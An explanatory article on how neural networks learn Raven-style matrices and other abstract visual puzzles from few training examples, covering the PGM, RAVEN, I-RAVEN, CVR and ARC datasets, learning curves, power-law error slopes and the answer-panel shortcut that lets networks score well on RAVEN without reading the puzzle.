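# Learning abstract visual puzzles from few training examples

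## The puzzles, the datasets and four kinds of scarcity

An abstract visual puzzle is a set of simple drawings that follow a hidden rule. The solver must work out the rule from the drawings alone and apply it, for instance by choosing a missing picture. The best-known puzzles are Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that John Raven and Lionel Penrose developed in Britain in 1936 and Raven published in 1938. Psychologists use the test to estimate fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar material, because it requires no reading or writing and very little instruction.

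In the late 2010s, machine learning researchers began to train neural networks on puzzles in the style of Raven's test. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the program's outputs match a set of known answers. Networks now score higher than people on some collections of puzzles, but usually after training on tens of thousands or millions of solved puzzles, while most people who take Raven's test have practised on few or none. Networks do much worse when training puzzles are scarce, and the size of the drop and the reasons for it depend a good deal on what exactly is scarce.

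### A small matrix, worked through

A Raven-style matrix is a 3×3 grid of pictures, called panels, with the last one missing. The eight panels in the grid are the context panels. The solver chooses from a set of answer panels, usually eight, only one of which correctly completes the grid.

Suppose the first row shows a white circle, a grey square and a black triangle. The second row shows a white square, a grey triangle and a black circle. The third shows a white triangle, a grey circle and a gap. Two attributes vary here, shape and shade. (An attribute is any property that a rule can govern; size, number and position are other common ones.) One rule is that the shade goes from white to grey to black along each row. The other is that every row has one circle, one square and one triangle, in any order. The third row lacks a black panel and a square, so the missing panel is a black square.

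Suppose also that the answer panels show every combination of these shapes and shades except the white circle. The black circle fits the shade rule but breaks the shape rule, since the row already has a circle. The grey square does the reverse. A solver who has noticed only the shade rule must guess among three black panels, and will be right a third of the time.

The puzzle itself does not define a correct answer. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out that a solver could in principle invent a reason for choosing any of the answer panels, and that the correct panel tends to be the one with the simplest justification. Solving a matrix therefore requires preferring some explanations over others.

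The rules come from a fairly short list. In 1990 Patricia Carpenter and two colleagues studied people's eye movements, errors and spoken reasoning on the advanced form of Raven's test and identified five. *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* (Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta, 2025) describes them: (1) a value stays constant along the row; (2) a quantity rises or falls from panel to panel; (3) one figure plus or minus another gives the third; (4) three values each appear once in the row; or (5) two values appear and the third place is empty. The example above uses the second and fourth rules. In Carpenter's account, the first rule is the easiest to find and the fifth is the hardest, and each additional rule adds to the load on working memory.

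### PGM, RAVEN and I-RAVEN

The standard form of Raven's test has 60 items, all drawn by hand. In *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) note that this is too few to train even simple statistical models, so researchers wrote programs that generate matrices in bulk.

The largest of the common datasets is PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices), built by Barrett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. Their program first samples between one and four triples from 29 possibilities. Each triple names a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For instance, "progression, shape, colour" means that the grey level of the shapes rises along the rows or the columns. The relations are progression, the logical operations AND, OR and XOR (under XOR, an item appears in the third panel if it appears in exactly one of the first two), and "consistent union",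 which is the shape rule of the worked example. The program then picks values that obey the chosen relations, fills in the remaining attributes and draws each panel as an 80×80-pixel image.

In many PGM puzzles the remaining attributes vary at random, and the solver has to learn to ignore these distractors. The best network in the original paper answered 62.6% of test puzzles correctly with distractors and 78.3% without. The standard "neutral" split has 1.2 million puzzles for training, 20,000 for validation and 200,000 for testing. Seven further splits hold back certain attribute values or rule combinations from training. Each puzzle has eight answer panels, so the chance level, meaning the accuracy of random guessing, is 12.5%.

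RAVEN, a 2019 dataset named after the psychologist, is smaller and visually richer. It has 42,000 training puzzles and 14,000 each for validation and testing. The puzzles come in seven layouts. A panel may hold a single central object, a 2×2 or 3×3 grid of objects, two halves side by side or one above the other, or an outer object with one or more objects inside it. The rules apply only along rows. RAVEN also has eight answer panels, so chance accuracy is 12.5%. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, report that the dataset's creators measured human accuracy at 84%.

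Małkiński and Mańdziuk count an average of 6.29 rules per RAVEN puzzle and 1.37 per PGM puzzle. Part of this gap probably comes from how the datasets define rules. "Constant" is a rule in RAVEN, so an attribute that never changes along the row adds to the total, but it is not among PGM's relations. The figures do not show that RAVEN is more than four times as hard as PGM.

I-RAVEN keeps RAVEN's context panels but replaces its answer panels, because a network could find the right answer from the original answer panels alone. It has the same size and chance level as RAVEN.

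### Odd-one-out, same-different and ARC

In an odd-one-out puzzle, the solver gets several images and has to find the one that breaks the rule the others share. The main example below is CVR (Compositional Visual Relations), which Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning*. Each puzzle has four images, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The dataset covers 103 rules, with up to 10,000 training puzzles for each.

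A same-different puzzle shows two or more shapes in one image, and the solver has to say whether they match, sometimes allowing for a shift, rotation or reflection. Many of the 23 problems in the 2011 Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) are same-different puzzles. Others concern spatial relations, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies in the middle. The answer is yes or no, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

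The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. In ARC, the solver instead sees a few demonstrations, each a coloured input grid paired with its correct output grid, and must produce the output for a new input. Every task has its own rule.

| Dataset | Training material | Answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGM, neutral split | 1,200,000 puzzles | one of 8 | 12.5% |
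| RAVEN, I-RAVEN | 42,000 puzzles each | one of 8 | 12.5% |
| CVR | up to 10,000 puzzles for each of 103 rules | one of 4 | 25% |
| SVRT | 23 problems, images generated as needed | yes or no | 50% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) | 400 training tasks, typically three demonstrations each | a whole grid | close to 0% |

### Training and scoring

A training instance is one complete puzzle together with its correct answer. For a matrix, a common method is to put each answer panel into the gap in turn and have the network give the completed grid a score. If the eight scores are s₁ to s₈, the network's probability for answer k is

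pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₈)).

Training then reduces the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. A network that scores all eight answers equally gives each a probability of 1/8 and has a loss of about 2.08. If the correct answer's score rises to 2 while the other seven stay at 0, its probability becomes 0.51 and the loss drops to 0.67. After each batch of puzzles, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In this basic set-up, the network receives the correct answer to each puzzle but not the rule behind it.

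Researchers divide the puzzles into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the validation set to choose settings such as the network's size and to decide when to stop training, and the test set to measure the accuracy they report. Barrett and colleagues did this with PGM. In an ordinary split, the test puzzles are new but come from the same generator and follow the same rules as the training puzzles, so a high score shows that the network can apply familiar rules to new puzzles.

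A learning curve plots test accuracy against the number of training instances. One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches higher accuracy from the same number of instances.

### Why the amount of practice matters

Psychologists took Raven's test to measure reasoning largely because people take it without practice. Someone who has practised on hundreds of matrices may know tricks specific to the test, which makes a high score weaker evidence of reasoning ability. Barrett and colleagues raise this problem for people and consider it more acute for networks, which can memorise a great deal. They chose not to publish a human baseline for PGM because they thought it would be misleading to compare people with no prior experience to networks with a controlled training set. Informally, they found that people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers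 often failed every question.

Ordinary Raven items are also hard for many people. *The latent organization of white matter microstructure* reports that participants in the German Dortmund Vital Study answered 64% of 48 five-option items correctly, even though their average IQ was 112.

Practice raises human scores somewhat. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites a meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests in which scores rose until about the third sitting and then seemed to level off. Learning within a single sitting seems weaker. Lozano and colleagues analysed 765 military recruits' answers to 34 matrix items to estimate whether each rule became easier with repetition. Only the progression rule became easier across the group. Adding and subtracting figures became easier for 19% of the recruits, and several rules became harder, perhaps from fatigue. People seem to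 bring most of their ability to find such rules to the test rather than learn it from the items.

Networks have often needed far more examples than people. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) compared its results with earlier human data on one SVRT problem, in which one shape may be the mirror image of the other. People learned the rule from about six examples on average, while the best of nine convolutional networks (a standard design for image recognition) stayed near chance after a million. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) recounts how deeper networks have since solved the SVRT problems. The nine networks were small by later standards, so the more lasting finding is the gap in the number of examples.

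Counting examples this way favours people, because an adult has had decades of visual experience before the first puzzle, while a network with random initial weights has had none. Zerroug and colleagues acknowledge this, and for a fairer comparison they also trained networks on a million unlabelled images from their dataset before showing them any puzzles. People still did far better with 20 puzzles per rule.

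### Inductive bias

Training data alone cannot determine how a learner should answer a new puzzle. If a learner must assign one of k answers to each of n possible puzzles, it has kⁿ possible functions from puzzles to answers. After m training puzzles, kⁿ⁻ᵐ of these functions fit the training set, and they divide equally among the k answers for any other puzzle. A learner that treats them all as equally likely therefore stays at chance on every new puzzle, whether it has trained on ten or on a million. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also starts with a learner that has no preference among the kⁿ functions, and uses it to show why some preference is necessary.

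An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that every learning procedure that takes only data as input must have one. The bias need not be an assumption the designer stated. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) finds biases in a network's building blocks, the optimisation algorithm, the order of the training material and data augmentation (making new training instances from old ones).

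Imagine a same-different task in which the training images contain only circles and squares. A learner could answer "same" whenever the two shapes match, or it could answer "same" only for two circles or two squares. Both solutions are right on every training image, but they disagree on two stars. The second is a shortcut, a regularity that gives the right answer in a dataset without the intended rule. With only two shapes in training, the choice between the solutions depends almost entirely on the learner's bias. If training included a hundred shapes, the shortcut would need a long list of matching pairs, and the general rule would be simpler by comparison.

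### Four meanings of "few examples"

Studies of scarcity do not all restrict the same thing, and a remedy for one shortage may do nothing for another.

The simplest way to make training data scarce is to limit the total number of puzzles. A researcher trains on a fraction of PGM or RAVEN without changing the mix of rules and objects. RAVEN is already fairly small by this measure, since PGM's training set is almost 29 times as large.

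A large dataset can still offer few puzzles per rule. Zerroug and colleagues trained networks on between 20 and 1,000 puzzles for each of CVR's 103 rules. At 1,000 per rule, the total is 103,000 puzzles, more than twice the size of RAVEN's training set. At 20 per rule, people averaged 78.7% on the 45 rules tested with human participants, while networks without earlier training scored between 26% and 30%, barely above chance. PGM, by contrast, has 1.2 million training puzzles that share 29 triples, an average of more than 40,000 puzzles per triple.

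A shortage of distinct objects or attribute values is easier to overlook, because adding more puzzles doesn't fix it. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) uses a set of tasks with 100 different objects. In the most severe condition, the networks train on puzzles made from five of the objects and are tested on the other 95. Five objects allow only five matching pairs and ten non-matching ones, few enough for a network to memorise. A test on objects, values or rule pairings that the researchers deliberately left out of training is called a held-out test. PGM has many puzzles but few attribute values, with only seven shape types, ten sizes and ten grey levels. CVR generates its shapes at random, so a network can train on very few puzzles per rule and still get a new shape in nearly every one.

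Finally, the solver may have only a few demonstrations of a rule it has never met, as in ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the report on that year's ARC competition, describes the format: grids of up to 30×30 cells with ten possible values per cell, a median of three demonstrations per task, and two attempts at each test input. People can solve these tasks without preparation. In ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, every task in the final set was solved by at least two members of the public, out of the two to ten who tried it. A Raven-style matrix has a somewhat similar structure, since its two complete rows act as demonstrations for the third, but a network trained on PGM has already met the rule thousands of times in other puzzles.

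ARC limits how much a solver sees of each rule, but not what it learned earlier. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether ARC solvers can reuse the rules they infer, treats the demonstrations as the only task-specific experience and notes that AI reasoning models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1. Those models see only a handful of demonstrations per task, but have already trained on an enormous amount of other material.

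## How accuracy changes with the number of training puzzles

The easiest kind of scarcity to measure is a small total number of training puzzles. For Raven-style matrices, the most complete learning curves are for two networks, CoPINet and DCNet. Their designers trained them on random subsets of the RAVEN and PGM datasets and tested them on the full test sets.

### Two networks on RAVEN and PGM

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) introduced CoPINet in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* and measured how its accuracy fell as they shrank the training set, partly out of fairness to people, who had no comparable training before they tried RAVEN. Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2022) later trained DCNet on subsets of the same sizes in *Effective Abstract Reasoning with Dual-Contrast Network*. Both networks learn from the correct answers alone and compare the eight answer panels with one another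 before choosing. DCNet also compares the completed third row with the first two.

| RAVEN puzzles | CoPINet | DCNet | PGM puzzles | CoPINet | DCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 658 | 44.5% | 60.1% | 293 | 14.7% | 15.9% |
| 1,316 | 57.7% | 71.9% | 1,172 | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| 2,625 | 65.6% | 79.8% | 4,688 | 18.4% | 25.8% |
| 5,250 | 74.5% | 84.4% | 18,750 | 22.1% | 34.0% |
| 10,500 | 80.9% | 88.0% | 75,000 | 32.4% | 43.1% |
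| 21,000 | 86.4% | 91.3% | 300,000 | 43.9% | 50.3% |
| 42,000 | 91.4% | 93.9% | 1,200,000 | 56.4% | 68.6% |

Both networks need far fewer puzzles to learn RAVEN than to learn PGM. With 658 RAVEN puzzles, about one sixty-fourth of the training set, CoPINet reaches 44.5% accuracy and DCNet 60.1%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. With the same fraction of PGM, 18,750 puzzles, they reach only 22.1% and 34.0%. DCNet scores higher after training on 1,316 RAVEN puzzles than after training on 1.2 million PGM puzzles.

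DCNet is more accurate than CoPINet at every training set size. On RAVEN, its lead is largest when there are few training puzzles, at 15.6 percentage points with 658 puzzles compared with 2.5 points with 42,000. CoPINet needs two to four times as many puzzles to reach similar accuracy. DCNet does as well with 21,000 puzzles as CoPINet does with 42,000, and nearly as well with 2,625 as CoPINet does with 10,500.

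Zhuo and Kankanhalli's PGM figures contain some misprints. Their table gives the full training set as 12,000,000 puzzles, ten times the correct number, and lists 293 puzzles as 0.25% of it, when they are about 0.024%. In the text, they describe 75,000 puzzles as a 64-fold reduction, when it is 16-fold. Their main results also give DCNet 93.6% on the whole of RAVEN, against 93.9% in the learning curve, but this difference is too small to affect anything below.

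The published curves show one accuracy for each training size, but not how much it would vary with a different random subset. The training sizes also exclude the validation puzzles, which Zhang and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. RAVEN has 14,000 validation puzzles. If the smallest runs used all of them, CoPINet benefited from many more puzzles with known answers than the 658 in the table.

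### How fast the error falls

Accuracy cannot rise past 100%, so gains near the top look small even when a network has removed most of its remaining mistakes. It is easier to compare the error, which is 100% minus the accuracy. In many areas of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of the number N of training examples:

E = a·N⁻ᵇ

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and b is its steepness. Given the errors E₁ and E₂ at two training sizes N₁ and N₂,

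b = log(E₁/E₂) / log(N₂/N₁).

To halve the error, one has to multiply the data by 2 to the power 1/b.

On RAVEN, DCNet's error falls from 39.9% with 658 training puzzles to 6.1% with 42,000. The error shrinks 6.5-fold with 64 times as much data, so the power-law exponent b is about 0.45, and halving the error takes about 4.7 times as much data. On PGM, the error falls from 66.0% with 18,750 puzzles to 31.4% with 1.2 million. The error shrinks only 2.1-fold for the same 64-fold increase in data, so b is about 0.18, and halving the error takes about 49 times as much data.

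The same calculation for CoPINet gives a slope of 0.45 on RAVEN and 0.14 on PGM. DCNet has the same slope on RAVEN. Over this range, DCNet makes fewer mistakes than CoPINet at each training set size, but it does not learn any faster from additional puzzles.

A power law can be fitted through any two points, so this calculation cannot show that error follows one. The points in between provide a partial check, and on RAVEN they fit fairly well. Each doubling of the data reduces DCNet's error by a factor of 1.29 to 1.42, which corresponds to slopes from 0.37 to 0.51.

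On PGM they fit badly. Going from 18,750 to 75,000 puzzles divides DCNet's error by 1.16, and going to 300,000 divides it by a further 1.14. The last fourfold increase, to 1.2 million, divides it by 1.58 and accounts for more than half of the total fall. Halving the remaining error would take about 59 million puzzles at the average slope of 0.18, about 10 million at the slope of the last step, and about a billion at the slope between 18,750 and 300,000. The first estimate, about fifty times the data, is a poor basis for predictions because the slope varies so much.

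Some error may remain however much data a network gets, because the network is too small or cannot represent the rule. Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that the error of a translation network of fixed size followed a power law plus a constant, E = a·N⁻ᵇ + c. Two data points are not enough to determine a, b and c. For example, if DCNet could never get below 3% error on RAVEN, b would be 0.59 instead of 0.45. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits this formula to seven dataset sizes at a time and checks how much b varies between repetitions. Nobody has published comparable repetitions for CoPINet or DCNet.

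With those reservations, neither slope is unusual. Hestness and colleagues measured a slope of 0.31 for networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and 0.49 when they counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's top five guesses. They projected 0.13 for translation. A slope therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the task. The comparison is loose because Hestness and colleagues adjusted the size of their networks to each training set, while Zhuo and Kankanhalli kept DCNet the same throughout.

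### Why the two datasets may differ

Part of the gap probably arises because the measurements start at different points on the learning curve. Hestness and colleagues found that their networks did no better than chance with fewer than about 25 photographs per category. They call this the small data region, and the power law holds only beyond it. PGM's smallest subsets seem to fall in such a region, since both networks score within four points of chance with 293 puzzles. CoPINet is still close to chance with 18,750. On RAVEN, both networks are past this region by 658 puzzles, so RAVEN's slope describes a later phase of learning than much of PGM's.

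The puzzles in PGM and RAVEN also differ. In PGM, a network has to work out whether the rules run along rows or columns, ignore distractors, and separate overlapping lines and shapes. PGM also has logical relations, such as XOR, with no direct equivalent among RAVEN's rules. But RAVEN has more rules per puzzle, which should make it harder.

How well a network's design suits the puzzles matters at least as much as the number of training puzzles. After training on 1.2 million PGM puzzles, DCNet still gets 31% wrong. *Learning to reason over visual objects* (2023) reports that two other networks, MLRN and STSN, get about 2% wrong after training on the same puzzles. The training set evidently contains enough information to learn the rules, so most of DCNet's remaining error comes from the network rather than the data. How quickly accuracy improves with more puzzles depends on both the network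 and the dataset.

MLRN's results also show that accuracy at a single training size can be misleading. MLRN scores 98.0% on PGM but only 29.8% on I-RAVEN, the version of RAVEN with repaired answer panels. *Learning to reason over visual objects* suggests that some aspect of MLRN's design is too closely tailored to PGM. That may be so, but MLRN also had 1.2 million training puzzles on PGM and only 42,000 on I-RAVEN. On CLEVR-Matrices, which has realistic three-dimensional objects and 48,000 training puzzles, it scored 30.8%. STSN scored 95.7% on I-RAVEN and 99.6% on CLEVR-Matrices. MLRN may need far more examples than STSN, and training both on small fractions of PGM would test this.

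### Other networks, photographs and much larger training sets

Hahne, Lüddecke and colleagues (2019), in *Attention on Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained a network called ARNe on growing fractions of PGM. Its accuracy was about 57% with 20% of the training set (240,000 puzzles), 87.6% with 35% (420,000) and 88.2% with all 1.2 million. Going from 20% to 35% therefore added some 30 points, and the remaining 780,000 puzzles added about half a point. This looks more like a threshold than a power law, because ARNe learns little below a certain amount of data and barely improves with more data above it.

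These results are not directly comparable to the PGM curves of CoPINet and DCNet, because ARNe was also given auxiliary labels. Each training puzzle came with twelve yes-or-no labels for the relations, object types and attributes involved in its rules. Without them, ARNe scored 12.55% after training on the full dataset, which is no better than chance. Tuning may also account for some of the apparent effect of data in such curves, since four versions of ARNe with slightly different settings scored between 78.3% and 87.6% at 35% of the data.

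Hahne and colleagues also tested ARNe on RAVEN. It scored 19.7% on the standard dataset, which has 10,000 puzzles per layout (including validation and test puzzles), and 92.2% with 50,000 per layout. CoPINet and DCNet score above 90% on the standard dataset, for a reason explained below.

V-PROM (Teney, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of puzzles made from photographs instead of drawings. A row might show three heart-shaped objects, or three different numbers of the same thing. The standard split has 103,323 training puzzles. Teney and colleagues trained four of their best networks on fractions of this set and found that accuracy grew almost linearly with the amount of data. The last thousand puzzles helped about as much as the first, whereas on PGM and RAVEN each additional thousand helps less and less once a network is well above chance. The networks trained on V-PROM were therefore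 still far from having learned all they could. The best reached 51.2% with the full set. Teney and colleagues interpret the near-linear growth as a sign that the networks rely on the particular examples they have seen and generalise weakly.

At the other extreme, Wei, Chen and Yuan (2023), in *Multi-Viewpoint and Multi-Evaluation with Felicitous Inductive Bias Boost Machine Abstract Reasoning Ability*, generated many more training puzzles than the 6,000 RAVEN supplies for each of its seven layouts. They trained one network, RS-CNN, on 80,000 puzzles per layout and another, RS-TRAN, on 155,000, about 13 and 26 times as many as RAVEN has. RS-CNN scored 95.1% on RAVEN and 99.3% on I-RAVEN, and RS-TRAN scored 98.4% and 98.7%. Wei and colleagues call a direct comparison with earlier networks unfair and conclude only that their designs do very well when data are abundant.

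They also trained each network at both sizes on a few layouts. The extra data had very different effects:

| Network and dataset | Layout | 80,000 puzzles | 155,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-CNN, RAVEN | 3×3 grid | 84.5% | 94.2% |
| RS-CNN, RAVEN | grid inside an outer object | 87.6% | 99.2% |
| RS-TRAN, I-RAVEN | 3×3 grid | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| RS-TRAN, I-RAVEN | grid inside an outer object | 95.2% | 95.4% |

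On puzzles where a grid sits inside an outer object, slightly less than doubling the training data cuts RS-CNN's error from 12.4% to 0.8% but barely changes RS-TRAN's. The slopes, calculated as above, would be about 4.1 and 0.06. Neither is believable as a general rule for how error falls with more data, and together they show how little one can infer from two training sizes.

More recently, in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat (2026) trained small language models in more than 1,000 runs on a different kind of puzzle, grids similar to those in ARC. Larger and broader training sets again helped unevenly. Accuracy fell sharply on puzzles unlike those in training, even when the only difference was the size of the grid.

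### The human score on RAVEN

These networks are usually compared with people, who scored 84.4% on RAVEN. CoPINet passes that score somewhere between 10,500 and 21,000 training puzzles, and DCNet matches it at 5,250. People did best on puzzles with a single central object, at 95.5%, and worst on 3×3 grids, at 79.5%. The human scores for the seven layouts are all multiples of 1/44, up to rounding, which suggests that each is based on a fairly small number of answers. The comparison is therefore rough, even without considering what the networks were doing.

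The human participants had not trained as the networks had, so the number of training puzzles a network needs to match them is more informative than its final score. DCNet needs a few thousand puzzles to match them. On V-PROM, people scored 77.8%, while the best network that Teney and colleagues tested scored 61.3%, even with the full training set and auxiliary labels.

General-purpose AI models now attempt abstract visual puzzles without first training on a large set in the same format. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9% on a collection of these puzzles, while less advanced models averaged 26.8%, close to chance.

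### Finding the answer without looking at the puzzle

The RAVEN curves probably do not measure how well networks learn rules. The program that generated RAVEN made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the correct one, so a solver can identify the correct answer by comparing the answer panels, without looking at the rest of the puzzle.

Suppose the correct answer is a large grey pentagon. The seven wrong answers might be:

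- a large grey triangle, a large grey square and a large grey hexagon (shape changed);
- a small grey pentagon and a medium grey pentagon (size changed);
- a large white pentagon and a large black pentagon (colour changed).

Even with the eight context panels hidden, the most common value of each attribute among the answers identifies the correct one. Five of the eight answers are pentagons, six are large and six are grey, and the correct answer is the large grey pentagon. Another method is to score each answer by adding up how many of the eight share its shape, its size and its colour. The correct answer scores 5 + 6 + 6 = 17, and every wrong answer scores 12 or 13. Both methods work because each wrong answer differs from the correct one in only one attribute. They become unreliable only when most of the wrong answers change the same attribute.

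Odouard and Mitchell describe this majority vote and note that networks trained on the answer panels alone can exceed 90% accuracy. Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected scores for these "context-blind" networks and for ordinary networks on RAVEN and I-RAVEN. In the table below, ResNet is a standard image-recognition network, WReN is the network that did best in the original PGM study, and SCL is a small network designed for matrices.

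| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, answer panels only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet, answer panels only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| WReN | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 95.0% |

CoPINet scored slightly higher on RAVEN when given only the answer choices than when given the whole puzzle. On I-RAVEN, a repaired version of the dataset, its accuracy fell by half. After training on all 42,000 I-RAVEN puzzles, it scored about the same as it had after training on 658 RAVEN puzzles.

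I-RAVEN's program prevents the vote by choosing the wrong answers differently. It changes one attribute in half of the answer panels, then does the same with other attributes, so that the values stay balanced. With three attributes, the eight answers could be every combination of pentagon or square, large or small, and grey or black. Each value then appears four times, so every vote is a tie and any of the eight could be the correct answer. Context-blind networks drop to about chance as a result. RAVEN-FAIR, another repaired version, is less thorough. Małkiński and Mańdziuk note that a context-blind ResNet still gets 17.2% on it, and they recommend I-RAVEN.

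I-RAVEN should be easier than RAVEN for a network that has learned only some of the rules, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain CoPINet's lower score. A solver who knows only that the answer is grey has a 25% chance of picking correctly from the four grey candidates in the balanced set just described, but a 17% chance with the six in the RAVEN example. Consistent with this, WReN and SCL both did better on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. They judge each answer panel separately, so they cannot compare the answers to find their most common features. ARNe also judges each answer separately, which would explain why it scored poorly on the standard RAVEN dataset while CoPINet did well.

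### What DCNet learned from RAVEN

Zhuo and Kankanhalli tested DCNet only on RAVEN and PGM, so there is no direct evidence of how far its accuracy would fall on I-RAVEN. They did, however, retrain it without the part that compares the answers with one another. Its accuracy dropped from 93.6% to 36.5% on RAVEN, but only from 68.6% to 57.8% on PGM. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they removed the corresponding part from a simplified CoPINet, whose accuracy fell from 86.2% to 20.8% on RAVEN and from 51.0% to 42.1% on PGM.

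Zhuo and Kankanhalli explain this by noting that RAVEN's wrong answers are very similar to the correct one, so a network has to compare them closely to tell them apart. But the same similarity also makes the majority vote possible. DCNet compares the answers by subtracting a summary of all eight from each one, and a panel that shares most of its values with the others tends to stand out after that subtraction. The network's design does not limit this comparison to the attributes that the rules govern.

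The shortcut seems the more likely explanation. When Zhuo and Kankanhalli removed the part of DCNet that compares the third row with the first two, the network lost only 0.8 points on RAVEN, compared with 5.1 on PGM. A network that relied on the rules should lose more accuracy than that without the row comparison, although it could still learn something about the rules from the third row alone. CoPINet, which compares answers in a similar way, lost half its accuracy once the vote stopped working. DCNet still scores 36.5% without comparing answers, which is well above chance, so it probably learned something about the rules too. Testing it on I-RAVEN would show how much.

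### Which curves survive

CoPINet's RAVEN curve is not a valid measure of learning rules, and DCNet's probably isn't either. The slope of 0.45 may mostly reflect how quickly a network learns to find the most typical of the eight answer pictures. DCNet matches people's score when it reaches 84.4% after 5,250 puzzles, but the comparison fails because DCNet may well have picked the most typical answer without using the puzzle itself.

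The PGM curves are much more reliable, though not completely. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list a context-blind ResNet that scores 22.4% on PGM, so the answer panels alone contain some clues to the correct answer. CoPINet scored 22.1% after 18,750 puzzles. At that size and below, it does no better than a network can without seeing the context panels, so we can't be sure it had learned any rules. DCNet passes 22.4% somewhere between 1,172 and 4,688 puzzles. The large gains that both networks make beyond 18,750 puzzles must come from something other than clues in the answer panels, most likely the rules. PGM therefore still provides evidence that networks need very large numbers of puzzles, although its slope of 0.18 is only an average.

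ARNe's results on PGM also remain valid for a learner that is told which relations and attributes matter. A majority vote cannot explain the V-PROM results, because the seven wrong answers show seven different objects, attributes or counts, and no value is more common than the rest. When Teney and colleagues shuffled the inputs as a check, their best network's accuracy fell to 12.5%. This check could not have detected a majority vote, because that network judges each answer separately, but it does rule out simpler clues in the individual pictures.

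RS-CNN and RS-TRAN also judge each answer separately, and both score about 99% on I-RAVEN after training on hundreds of thousands of puzzles. SCL and STSN reach about 95% with the standard 42,000, although both figures are the best of five runs and STSN also trained on rotated and flipped copies of the puzzles. A learning curve for networks like these on small fractions of I-RAVEN would be a better guide than any of the RAVEN curves above to how much accuracy drops with fewer training puzzles.

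## Why few examples favour memorising objects over learning the relation

The learning curves above show how accuracy falls with fewer training puzzles, but they don't show what a network learns instead of the rule. Researchers usually study this by training networks on same-different tasks, which are much simpler than matrices, with a limited number of different objects.

### Twenty-five pairs out of ten thousand

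In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) built a same-different task from 100 written characters, each a small grey image. They trained networks on pairs made from some of the characters and tested them on pairs made only from the rest. Say Eren and colleagues still used this kind of test in November 2026.

One hundred objects make 10,000 ordered pairs. A network trained on five of the objects can be shown at most 25 of these pairs, five matching and 20 non-matching, or 0.25% of the total. Webb and colleagues' training set for this condition had 40 puzzles. It contained each non-matching pair once and 20 random draws from the five matching pairs, so that both answers were equally common. A larger training set made from the same five objects would only repeat these 25 pairs.

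The training data don't determine the answers for the other 9,975 pairs. The intended rule scores 100% in training, but so does a lookup table that lists the five matching pairs and returns "different" for everything else. On a test of new objects where half the pairs match, the rule scores 100% and the table 50%. Which of the two a network learns depends on its inductive bias.

Adding training objects gives a network more to memorise. This helps it learn the relation only if that is easier for it than memorising many objects, and for some networks it never is.

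### Why a plain network fails on unseen objects

One simple design, a fully connected network with one-hot inputs, fails on unseen objects because nothing in it connects an object on the left with the same object on the right. Every unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of all the inputs. Suppose each object's one-hot code is a list of 100 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 in that object's own place. Two objects then need 200 inputs, and the same object switches on a different input depending on whether it is on the left or the right.

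Let u_a be the weights leading out of object a's input on the left, and v_b the weights leading out of object b's input on the right. The first layer receives u_a + v_b, and the rest of the network, g, turns this sum into an output:

f(a, b) = g(u_a + v_b).

Training changes a weight only when the input it multiplies is not zero. If object c never appears in training, both of its inputs are 0 in every puzzle, so the gradients for u_c and v_c are zero and these weights keep their random starting values. Some training methods shrink all weights a little at each step, but that adds no information about c.

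Now take two unseen objects, c and d:

f(c, c) = g(u_c + v_c)
f(c, d) = g(u_c + v_d).

The weights v_c and v_d are drawn independently from the same distribution, and neither influenced g or u_c, so replacing one with the other does not change the output's distribution. If the network outputs "same" for (c, c) with probability p over random starting weights, it also outputs "same" for (c, d) with probability p. Its expected accuracy on the two pairs is therefore (p + 1 − p)/2, or 50%, whatever p is, though a particular network may get both right by luck.

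This argument holds for any number of puzzles and any number of training objects short of all 100. Even if the network trained on 98 of them, it would still be at chance on the last two, so scarce training data is not the cause of failure in this case.

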